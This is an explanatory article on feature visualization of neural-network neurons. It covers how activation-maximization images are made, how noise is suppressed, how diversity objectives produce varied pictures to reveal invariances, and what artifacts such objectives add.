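# How far feature visualizations of single neurons can be trusted, and the artifacts that diversity objectives add

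## How is a picture made of what a neuron responds to?

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what a single part of a neural network detects. A program synthesizes an image that makes one chosen neuron respond strongly, and a person tries to say what the image shows. If it shows fur, the person will guess that the neuron detects fur. Researchers label neurons this way and use the labels to explain how a network reaches its answers or to find its mistakes.

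The guess can be wrong because an image that excites a neuron need not look like anything the network will process in use. One image may also show only part of what the neuron responds to. Methods that produce several images at once and reward differences between them can add content unrelated to the neuron. How much to trust a picture depends on how it was made.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) treats feature visualization as the same search on artificial neurons. Because the whole network is on a computer, the experimenter can calculate how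 each pixel affects the response, which Hubel and Wiesel could not do.

### Neurons, channels and layers

Most of the classic pictures come from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network has 22 layers, counting only those with adjustable weights. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and replaces negative results with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron.

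In the original design, the layer that the visualization literature calls mixed4a outputs a block of 14 × 14 × 512 numbers. The 14 × 14 grid covers positions in the image, and 512 is the number of different detectors. The network applies each detector with the same weights at every position, producing a 14 × 14 map of activations called a channel. A neuron in the strict sense is one cell of one map, so the layer has 512 channels and 100,352 neurons. In practice people use the term "neuron" loosely, and a label such as "mixed4a, unit 11" usually refers to a channel.

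### Climbing towards a high activation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the basic method its name, activation maximization. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives image $x$. The method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x\,:\,\|x\|=\rho} a(x),$$

the image with the highest activation among all images of a fixed overall intensity $\rho$. Without some such limit, the search could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. For a neuron in the first layer the answer is known in advance: its activation depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, so the best image is a scaled copy of the weights. Deeper in the network no such formula exists, and the program has to search:

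1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network and read off the neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly.
4. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a/\partial x_t$.
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising, or for a set number of steps.

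Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after each step to keep its intensity at the average for their data. The arithmetic is the same as in ordinary training, except that each step changes the image instead of the weights.

A climb of this kind finds a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each neuron, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. The search is therefore repeatable, at least on those networks, but the neuron might also respond to something quite different that none of the climbs reached.

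They also showed each finished pattern to the other neurons, a check that later work has often skipped. Most patterns turned out to be fairly specific to their own neuron, but this isn't guaranteed in a larger classifier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximizing one neuron can activate others in the same layer even more strongly, and that an image made for the "hartebeest" output tends to excite the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike. The picture then doesn't show what is distinctive about the hartebeest neuron.

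The picture also depends on what the program maximizes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that set the standard recipe, distinguishes a neuron objective from a channel objective. The neuron objective maximizes the activation at one position, so only the part of the image that feeds into that position matters. The channel objective maximizes the whole map, so the preferred pattern can appear all over the image. The article's appendix shows this for an early layer, where each neuron covers only a small patch of the image and the channel pictures are a tiling of such patches. Most pictures in the article use the channel objective, so repetition in them doesn't show that the neuron needs repetition.

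### Why the plain search ends in noise

The procedure above, with nothing added, produces a very high activation when applied to a modern classifier, but the image looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but no person would recognize one in it. Its patterns are high-frequency, meaning that brightness and colour jump from one pixel to the next.

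Part of the reason is that the program can change every number in the image separately, and a colour image 224 pixels square holds 150,528 of them. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly alike, but maximizing $a(x)$ doesn't require that. Many tiny changes along the gradient add up to a large change in activation without forming a shape. The same sensitivity underlies adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network's answer changes. A similar search can turn a photograph of a school bus into a nearly identical image that the network labels "ostrich".

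The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many networks contain strided convolutions, which skip positions as they slide across a map, and pooling operations, which reduce each small block of a map to one number. When the program traces the gradient back through these operations, some pixels receive a larger share than their neighbours. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which every step adds to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully understand it. They add that a long enough search usually reveals some of what the neuron detects, though it is obscured by noise.

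### Keeping the noise down

One remedy is to penalize fine detail. The program maximizes $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ measures roughness and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image a little at each step has much the same effect, since a blur weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. But edges are fine detail too, so the penalty suppresses them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and preserves edges, only partly solves this.

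Another remedy, transformation robustness, is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each measurement. The search then favours images that still activate the neuron after these changes. A checkerboard that excites the neuron only when it lines up with the network's internal grid loses much of its effect after a one-pixel shift, whereas a patch of fur is still recognisable as fur. Even small random shifts help a good deal.

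The remaining remedy changes how the program describes the image. If the image is described by its pixels, lightening a patch of sky means changing hundreds of values together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead use the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves from broad to fine, and let the search adjust the strength of each wave. They scale the waves by how much of each a natural image contains, so that a step of a given size changes the broad waves a lot and the fine ones only slightly. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the program measures their correlation in the training images and works with combinations that are uncorrelated.

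Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write a procedure of this kind in one line:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\nabla_{z}\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_t))\big).$$

Here $z$ holds the strengths of the waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into an image, $\tau$ is the random transformation for that step and $\eta$ is the step size.

Unlike a penalty, the Fourier description leaves the objective alone, so the same images count as peaks, but it changes the route the search takes and therefore which peak it is likely to reach. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not settle whether it merely speeds up the search or acts as a hidden preference for smooth images. Ordinary pixel-by-pixel search kept improving for as long as they ran it, which suggests that the pixel search is only slow. Yet with every other remedy switched off, the Fourier version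 still seemed to show less noise. If the route does affect which peak is reached, then some of what a viewer sees reflects the choice of coordinates.

For most pictures in the article they combined the Fourier description with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step size to each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the program did the following, in this order:

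- pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges;
- shift it at random by up to 16 pixels;
- scale it by a random factor from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05;
- rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels;
- crop the padding.

None of these numbers follows from a theory of what neurons detect. They are settings that gave good pictures.

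### Synthesized images and photographs

A much simpler way to see what excites a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, commonly the top nine. These dataset examples are real photographs, so they need no techniques to suppress noise.

Real photographs are hard to interpret because each contains many things at once. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, and one cannot tell whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The collection may also lack an image that would settle the question. Marking the spot where the response is strongest doesn't always help. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that in a vision transformer, a type of network that mixes information from across the whole image, the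 most active patch often accompanies a response without causing it. One detector seemed from its active patches to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

Synthesis can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If a neuron responds to a bird but not to the branch it sits on, drawing the branch would not raise the activation, so optimization does not favor including it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger claim that a synthesized image establishes a causal link, because the optimizer added everything in it to raise the activation.

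This is nearly right for the bare objective $a(x)$, which almost nobody uses. When the search also includes a smoothness penalty or a reward for variety among several images, an element may appear only because it improves that term. The causal link also holds only for the synthetic image and does not establish how the neuron responds to photographs. Olah and colleagues rely on both kinds of evidence. Their visualization of a dog-head detector in InceptionV1 has anatomically impossible geometry, and they use photographs to confirm their interpretation. Photographs also show what produces a moderate response, which a search for the maximum cannot. For the curve detectors in layer mixed3b, images with a strong response show curves at the expected angle, while images with a moderate response show imperfect or tilted ones.

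Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these methods on one scale, according to how strongly they constrain the image. Free search, with its adversarial noise, is at one end, and choosing among existing photographs is at the other. Penalties and transformations fall between them, followed by learned models of natural images, which give the most realistic synthesized images. However, these learned models also reintroduce correlations from their training data. A model trained on photographs in which birds sit on branches may well add a branch, and the viewer cannot easily tell whether it came from the neuron or from the model.

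The drawback of weak constraints can also be measured. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the technique to a network that predicts human brain activity, and avoided learned image models for the reason just given. They targeted a whole brain region, the fusiform face area, which responds to faces. The synthesized image had recognizable facial features and drove the predicted response to 0.34, against 0.08 for a portrait photograph. The ratio of about four is rough because it relies on one photograph, but the image still shows the region's predicted response well outside the range that an ordinary face produces.

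*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off as the 2017 article. Retrieved photographs may activate a detector only weakly, while optimized images may activate it strongly but look like nothing in the natural world.

### Recent uses

Researchers developed feature visualization for convolutional networks but have since applied it to other networks too. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. It has no channels in the original sense, so Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in that list, across all patches, as the equivalent of a channel. With 1,000 steps per image, they got recognizable ladybird spots and butterfly wings from three convolutional networks, and vaguer images without clear outlines from the transformer ViT-B/16. They attribute the difference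 to the way transformers process images, but their comparison cannot rule out that a method tuned on convolutional networks suits transformers less well.

Others now maximize the features of sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) did this for ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, using a total-variation penalty and random transformations. A "golf ball" feature produced pictures of golf balls. For the transformer in the same study, Flovik instead checked the features with heat maps over real images. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the maximization method to a network for images of patients' nerve cells. Its objective penalizes bright pixels to promote dark backgrounds. Because the penalty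 favours a dark background whatever the feature detects, a dark background in these pictures is not evidence about the feature.

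## Why ask for several pictures, and how does a diversity objective make them differ?

A search for the highest activation returns one image, even when the neuron would respond almost as strongly to many others. For example, a complex cell in the visual cortex responds to a patch of parallel stripes with a certain orientation and width, wherever the stripes fall. A simple cell responds to the same kind of patch, but stops responding if the stripes shift so that the light and dark bars swap places. Neuroscientists call the position of the stripes their phase, and describe the complex cell as phase-invariant.

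*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses two standard models of the complex cell to explain what an ordinary search misses. One of them, the energy model, adds the squared outputs of two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes at phase $\phi$, the outputs are proportional to $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$. Since $\cos^2\phi+\sin^2\phi=1$, the response is the same at every phase, so searches from different random starts can end at different phases.

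Hubel and Wiesel's model of a complex cell pools several simple cells that prefer different phases, and any unevenness among them makes the complex cell respond slightly more to one phase than to the rest. In the version that Cadena and colleagues simulated, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase. Yet four of six independent searches from random noise returned the same patch, the one with the highest response. A simple cell would have produced the same kind of picture. The patch correctly shows which orientation and stripe width the complex cell prefers, but it doesn't show that phase hardly matters.

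A change that leaves the activation nearly the same, like this shift in phase, is an invariance. Neurons in deeper layers can also respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image, which Nguyen and colleagues call facets. One neuron in CaffeNet, for example, responds to both human faces and lion faces. Someone looking at photographs can also miss facets, because the nine that activate a neuron most may all show the same one.

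Repeating the search from different random starts often produces similar pictures, as Erhan and colleagues had already found on small networks. Nguyen and colleagues list several other ways to get variety. The program can add noise to the image at every step, block some of the network's internal paths while it computes the gradient, or start from averages of clustered photographs. It can also maximize a second neuron along with the first, so that "bird" with "apron" and "bird" with "candles" give two different pictures of a bird. A diversity objective is more direct because the program also maximizes how much the pictures differ.

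### Comparing images by their texture

With a diversity objective, the program optimizes a batch of $n$ images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ together. It maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) + \lambda\, D(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the activation that image $x_i$ produces, $D$ is a number that grows as the images become less alike, and $\lambda$ is the diversity weight. With $\lambda=0$ the images have no influence on one another, and the program simply runs $n$ separate searches. What counts as a difference depends on $D$.

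*Feature Visualization* takes its $D$ from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of a given painting. The program runs each image through the network and reads off the activations in one layer. Write $h_{p,i}(x)$ for the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The Gram matrix of the image has one entry for every pair of channels:

$$G_{i,j}(x)=\sum_{p} h_{p,i}(x)\,h_{p,j}(x).$$

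An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. For a layer with 512 channels the matrix has 512 × 512 entries. The program writes the matrix of image $k$ out as one long list of numbers, $g_k$, and computes

$$D=-\sum_{k}\sum_{m\neq k}\frac{g_k\cdot g_m}{\|g_k\|\,\|g_m\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the products of matching entries sum to zero. The double sum covers every pair of images, and the minus sign makes $D$ rise as similarity falls.

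For example, suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, one for curves and one for fur. Image A has curves at both positions and no fur, so its flattened Gram matrix is (2, 0, 0, 0). Image B has curves at both positions and fur at one of them, which gives (2, 1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.76, compared with 1 for two identical images, so the diversity objective rewards adding the fur. Moving the fur to the other position would earn no further reward, because the Gram matrix sums over positions and would stay the same.

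This makes the Gram matrix a summary of texture. The documentation of Lucent, a software library for making these pictures, describes the diversity term as very close to style transfer, except that it penalizes similarity of style instead of encouraging it. Such a term would work poorly for the complex cell, because when stripes shift, the responses in a convolutional layer mostly shift with them, and the Gram matrix hardly changes.

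### Keeping the closest pair apart

Cadena and colleagues wanted to find exactly that kind of invariance, and their objective keeps track of position. The program maximizes

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $a$, $n$ and $\lambda$ mean the same as before. $P(x_i)$ is the probability that a separate model of natural images, PixelCNN++, assigns to the image, and $\alpha$ sets how much that probability counts. Cadena and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.0005$ after looking at some trial images. The last term contains the distance between two images,

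$$d(x_i,x_j)=\|u(x_i)-u(x_j)\|_2,$$

where $u(x)$ lists all the activations, for every channel at every position, in the convolutional layer just before the neuron's own. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them and take the square root. Only the smallest distance in the batch counts, so the program can raise this term only by separating the two images that are most alike.

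They apply this objective to a single neuron, using images just large enough to cover the area that can affect it. A channel objective would make every result look shift-invariant, whether or not the individual neurons were. They also fix the overall intensity of each image at half the average for photographic patches of the same size, so that images cannot become more different by gaining contrast.

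Why use the minimum distance between images instead of the average? Striped patches of every phase lie on a circle, because each is a mixture of the same two patches in proportions $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$. Six images on a circle of radius 1 could form two clumps of three at opposite points, which would show only two phases, or they could spread out evenly. With two clumps, nine of the 15 pairs are at distance 2 and six are at distance 0. With even spacing, six pairs are at distance 1, six at $\sqrt3$ and three at 2.

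| Arrangement of six images | Average squared distance | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite clumps of three | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced | 2.4 | 1.49 | 1 |

The average squared distance is the same for both arrangements, while the minimum distance is clearly larger for the evenly spaced one. On the full circle, even spacing also has the higher average straight-line distance, contrary to Cadena and colleagues' argument that the average distance would favour the clumps. Their argument is stronger for a neuron that responds to only part of the circle. If the six images have to stay within a quarter of it, two clumps at the ends have an average distance of 0.85, against 0.70 for even spacing, so an objective based on the average would produce duplicates.

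The Gram-matrix objective has a related weakness, in that a few very different images can make up for two that are nearly the same. The objective adds up cosine similarities over all pairs. For two lists scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so adding up the similarities amounts to using an average squared distance.

Nguyen and colleagues ask of all such methods how far apart the images should be and by what measure, and neither formula settles this. The Gram matrix rewards a new texture, and the preceding-layer distance also rewards a new position. A set of pictures will mostly show the kind of variety that its measure rewards.

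### Curves, fur and balls in InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* gives three examples in which the diversity term improved on a single picture. In one, for mixed4a, unit 97, it produced four different curved patterns. In another, for mixed5a, unit 9, it produced several types of ball that look quite different from one another. That set supports a broader label than any one of its pictures would.

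For mixed4a, unit 143, the extra pictures changed the interpretation. The single image had eyes, and all its curved edges bent downward, so one might conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the images made with the diversity term had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, but they all had a fur texture. Photographs that activate the channel broadly confirmed that it detects fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

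The variety helped in this case by showing that eyes aren't necessary, since an image without them still activates the channel. That inference only holds if the eyeless image activates the channel strongly. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because it adds activation and diversity together, and if diversity has a high enough weight, the program will reduce activation to increase diversity. This can also add things to the pictures that have nothing to do with the channel. The three examples were chosen as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a diversity term helps.

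### How much variety a neuron tolerates

To balance diversity against activation, Cadena and colleagues run the search with a series of diversity weights, each double the one before, from 0.02 to 20.48. For each neuron, they keep the largest weight at which the batch's average activation stays above a threshold. For the complex-cell model, the threshold is 80% of the maximum, because the model's response stays above that level at every phase.

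On this model, a diversity weight of about 2 spreads the six images evenly over the phases, whereas most of the separate searches had returned the same patch. At higher weights the activation falls, and the method begins to include images that the cell does not respond to well. A simulated simple cell, which has no phase invariance, gave a curve of activation against diversity with a clearly different shape. The distance reached at the chosen weight can therefore be used to measure how invariant a neuron is.

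They then tested VGG-19, another classifier trained on ImageNet, and raised the threshold to 90%. For the 256 channels of its layer conv3_1, the diversity term increased the smallest distance between two images at least twofold, and in some cases a hundredfold, while the average activation fell by no more than a tenth. The largest factors can be misleading because the baseline is the smallest distance in a batch made without the term. If two of those searches end at nearly the same image, the baseline is close to zero, and even a small increase in distance produces a large factor.

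The 90% threshold has two weaknesses. Cadena and colleagues chose it by looking at the images, and it applies to the batch's average activation, so a batch with five images at 94% and one at 70% would pass. Anyone who bases a claim on a single image should check that image's own activation.

To test whether the architecture alone could account for the tolerance, they repeated the procedure on a network built like VGG-19 but with random weights. Its neurons were much less invariant, so the tolerance in VGG-19 seems to come from training.

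The sets also showed different kinds of tolerance. One conv3_1 neuron responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid lines can have any position and orientation, and the background can be any colour, but the spacing and darkness of the lines matter. Another neuron in the same layer responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view. The circle has to be there, but its size and colours can vary. Cadena and colleagues call neurons like the first texture detectors and neurons like the second shape detectors.

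Such descriptions rest on looking at pictures, so the researchers added two tests. For texture, they optimized a larger image so that every crop would activate the neuron, and compared the average activation of the crops with that of the original six images. A texture detector responds well to all the crops, but a shape detector does not, because no image can have the right shape in the right place in every crop. For shape, they averaged the six images two at a time, in all 15 combinations, and measured the response to the blends. Blending ruins a texture, but a tolerant shape detector still responds strongly. In the layers they studied, neurons that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other, most clearly in the conv3 group.

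The crop test also shows a drawback of the channel objective. One conv3_1 neuron responds to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but the large image optimized for all crops has only slanted edges and no circle. Maximizing a whole channel on a large image is much the same procedure, so it can make a shape detector look like a texture detector.

The same methods gave different results for ResNet-50, a later classifier with connections that skip over layers. At the 90% threshold, its early neurons allowed less diversity on average than those of VGG-19, and almost none were phase-invariant. The two networks learned from the same photographs and classify them about equally well. Cadena and colleagues think ordinary activation maximization would not have shown the difference between their early neurons.

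### Testing the pictures in living animals

We can test a synthesized image on an artificial neuron by running it through the network and reading the activation, but images for a biological neuron come from a model of the cell, which may be wrong. Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts the responses of cells in monkeys' primary visual cortex, and again found simple and complex cells. They concluded that these cells probably have no other major invariances, which is a strong claim because it depends on both the model and the search.

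In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to mice. They recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs and trained networks to predict the responses. For each neuron, they synthesized 20 images that differed as much as possible pixel by pixel, with each image required to produce at least 85% of the best image's response in the model. They then showed the synthesized images to the mice. As a control, they also applied the method to simulated cells, and it produced identical stripes for simple cells and stripes with varied phases for complex cells.

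The next day, Ding and colleagues showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, which is strong but below the predicted 85%. The neurons were picked at random from those with very diverse image sets, so the figure applies to neurons with a lot of invariance. The team also showed images that were just as far from the best image, but in random directions. The neurons responded much less to these, so their tolerance is specific to certain changes.

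Many of the mouse neurons had an invariance that Ding and colleagues describe as new. These neurons respond strongly when one part of their field of view contains a fixed pattern and the other part contains almost any crop of a particular texture. The researchers also searched more than 41 million crops of photographs for natural counterparts. Only 0.006% of the crops reached the 85% level in the model, and these resembled the synthesized images but were less varied. A search through a modest collection of photographs would probably have found few of them.

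### Searching without gradients

The objectives described so far require the gradient, and therefore full access to the network or to a model of the brain. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm produces lists of 4,096 numbers, a pretrained generator network turns each list into an image, and the algorithm uses the responses to those images to produce better lists.

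Their method starts from a reference image $x^*$ that strongly activates the neuron. It looks for images $x$ that make

$$\|u_\kappa(x)-u_\kappa(x^*)\|_2 \ \text{large} \quad\text{and}\quad |a(x)-a(x^*)| \ \text{small},$$

where $u_\kappa$ lists the activations in a chosen layer $\kappa$, or the pixels themselves. There is no diversity weight. The algorithm ranks candidates on both counts and favours those that no other candidate beats on one count while at least matching them on the other. The images also don't compete with one another, as they do in a batch with a diversity objective. Each tries to get away from the reference, and variety among them comes from repeating the search with different random starts.

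Tausani and colleagues tested 77 output neurons, each standing for one object category, in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples. They made ten images per neuron. When the search maximized distance in pixels, the images were on average 271 away from the reference, considerably more than the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, and activation fell by 34% on average. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the reference produced smaller pixel distances, and the most extreme of these changes reduced activation much more. Still, a neuron that loses a third of its response is invariant only in a loose sense, and hardly any of these images would pass the 90% threshold that Cadena and colleagues used.

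What varied between the images depended on the layer in which the search maximized distance. Maximizing distance in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A simple classifier could identify the layer from the finished images with over 80% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The variation a "cup" neuron appears to tolerate therefore depends on where the experimenter measures difference, and a set of images made with one measure cannot rule out other invariances.

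Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. For the adversarially trained network, people did best with images made by maximizing pixel distance, and worse as the search moved to deeper layers. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the deep-layer images were easiest to recognize. Both sets of images came from a generator trained on natural images, which limits what the search can find. The images for the ordinary network lacked the fine noise that usually appears in its visualizations, and Tausani and colleagues attribute this to the generator.

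### Several prompts for one neuron

For a language model, the counterpart of a synthesized image is a prompt that strongly activates a neuron. Text cannot be adjusted in small steps, so the program replaces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the gradient to shortlist replacements. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, add a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable, but no diversity objective. Their prompts still vary somewhat, because searches from different random starts get stuck in very different places. In 60 runs on one neuron of the model Pythia-12B, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The strongest prompts contained "for example", "i.e." or the misspelling "exmaple", and one had the Spanish "ejemplo". But this variety is partly due to failed searches. The prompts almost always concerned examples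 only above an activation of about 5, and a run that stops at 2.4 may reveal little about what the neuron mainly does. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, likewise found that the starting prompt strongly affects the outcome for sparse-autoencoder features of the model Gemma 2 2B. Their program builds up its own starting prompts and keeps them in separate groups, so that near-copies of one successful prompt cannot crowd out the rest. This helps the search avoid getting stuck and gives the user several independent examples for each feature.

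## What artifacts does a diversity objective introduce, and why?

A diversity objective rewards any difference its formula can measure between the pictures, even one that has nothing to do with the neuron. *Feature Visualization* reports that this can add unrelated elements, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For the channel that responds to balls (mixed5a, unit 9), the diversity term does not clearly separate soccer balls from golf balls and tennis balls, as it ideally would.

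The article reports both artifacts but doesn't state how often either occurs or identify the channels where it found unrelated eyes. We found no later study that measures how often they occur. Lucent's documentation describes the diversity objective without warning about artifacts. The explanations below come mostly from working through the formulas.

Eyes can appear in a picture even without a diversity term. For the fur-texture channel (mixed4a, unit 143), the ordinary search produced eyes without the term, and some of the pictures made with it had none. Perhaps eyes raise that channel's activation slightly, since fur surrounds them in photographs of dogs. In a diverse set, eyes may also appear in one picture because they make it differ from the pictures without them. The presence of eyes alone therefore doesn't show whether the channel responds to them or whether the diversity term added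 them.

Other visualization methods also produce irrelevant features, which *VITAL* (2025) lists as a general fault of existing methods. It gives the example of grass, which should not matter to a neuron that detects birds' beaks but may activate channels in many bird photographs and so mislead the interpretation.

### How an irrelevant eye raises the score

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and someone wants two different images for the fur channel. Both images start with a fur activation of 1 at each position and no eye activation, so their cosine similarity is 1.

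Now the program draws an eye in one of the images, giving that image eye activations of (1, 0). By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example with curves and fur, the similarity falls to about 0.756.

The fur activations are still (1, 1) in both images, so the new image is no better as an example of what excites the fur channel. But the objective has risen by about $0.49\lambda$, because the diversity term counts the pair twice. The similarity is 0.94 with an eye activation of 0.5 and 0.38 with an activation of 2, so a conspicuous eye raises the objective much more than a faint one.

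A real layer offers many more opportunities of this kind. With 512 channels, the Gram matrix has 262,144 entries, and only 1,023 of them (0.4%) involve any given channel. The target channel's entries are probably among the largest, because the search drives its activation up, but most of the ways two images can differ don't involve it.

The article doesn't explain why eyes in particular appear. One guess is that ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, so many channels probably respond to parts of animal faces, and a single eye changes many entries at once.

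The extra eye shows that the fur channel tolerates eyes. Cadena and colleagues, who were looking for invariances, would count this as a finding. The eye misleads only a viewer who takes it for part of what the channel detects. A diverse set shows both what a neuron responds to and what it ignores, but a viewer can't tell which is which from the pictures alone.

### More pictures than kinds of ball

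The formula by itself allows a clean separation of the balls. In another invented case, three kinds of ball excite the channel equally, and each has a surface texture that activates its own set of channels in the layer used for comparison. Three pictures, each showing a different kind of ball, would then have a similarity of 0 for every pair, the best possible score.

With four pictures, at least two have to show the same kind or a mixture. The program can still make two soccer-ball pictures less alike by changing something else, such as the colours or the background. If a neuron has only one facet, every large difference within the batch has to come from something the neuron doesn't respond to or from a loss of activation. Asking for more pictures can therefore produce unnatural variation.

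Real balls also share features such as a round outline, so the scores for separate and mixed pictures may be closer than in this example. The search starts from noise and can stop at a mixture even when a cleaner set would score higher. The article doesn't test which of these causes affected its ball pictures.

### When the weight is too large

In the fur example, adding the eye did not lower the activation. The program could instead remove the fur from one image and leave only the eye. This lowers the similarity to 0, which adds $2\lambda$ to the objective, but that image's average fur activation falls from 1 to 0. The net gain is $2\lambda-1$, which is larger than the $0.49\lambda$ from adding an eye to the fur when $\lambda$ is above about 0.66. With a weight that large, a set of pictures for a fur channel could include one with no fur.

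Cadena and colleagues saw a milder form of this in two neurons from layer conv3_2 of VGG-19. When the weight became too large, the activation dropped substantially and the images began to deteriorate.

Requiring a minimum activation can therefore rule out some artifacts, but not an eye that does not lower the neuron's activation. Such an eye improves the score whenever the diversity term has a weight above zero. Lowering the weight reduces how much the eye adds to the score, and the techniques that suppress noise may then keep it from forming, but the objective does not guarantee this.

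The effect of a given weight also depends on the neuron. Cosine similarity stays the same if all the activations in an image double, so the diversity reward has the same range whether a neuron's activation peaks at 5 or at 500. A weight that hardly affects the stronger neuron's pictures could make the diversity reward outweigh the weaker neuron's activation. An example in Lucid, the code library released with the 2017 article, uses a weight of 100 to make four pictures for the ball channel. This number can't be compared with the 0.02 to 20.48 that Cadena and colleagues tried, because their weight multiplies a distance rather than a cosine similarity. They chose the weight separately for each neuron, which avoids the problem of scale.

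### What the chosen measure rewards

In Lucent, the user chooses the layer whose activations go into the Gram matrix. Experiments by Tausani and colleagues showed that the choice of layer affects whether pictures differ in contrast, texture or viewpoint. Artifacts can also depend on this choice.

A clear illustration comes from a neighbouring problem. Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues, in *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers* (2026), worked with metamers, which are images that differ physically but produce the same output from a model. Their model is a simple imitation of an early stage of the visual pathway. It responds only to detail of medium fineness and ignores overall brightness. They synthesized pairs of images to match the model's output for a photograph of Albert Einstein, and added a different term to the objective for each pair:

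| What the added term rewarded | How the two images differed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no added term) | People could not tell them apart |
| Perceptual distance | The face was brighter in one and darker in the other |
| Difference in coarse detail | One had a high-contrast diagonal grating across it |
| Difference in vertical structure | One had more vertical structure and the other more horizontal |

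All of these images match the photograph in the model's output, so the grating doesn't affect that output. It appeared because the researchers rewarded differences in coarse detail. They knew how their model worked, so they could not mistake the grating for something it detects, but someone studying an unfamiliar neuron easily could. The experiment is only an analogy, because it matched a model's whole output instead of maximizing a neuron's activation.

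The two images made without an added term differed about as much in mean squared error as the other pairs, but the difference was fine noise, which people are bad at telling apart. A diversity term that measures pixel differences could also reach a high value without adding any variety that a viewer would notice.

### Parts of the image that don't affect the neuron

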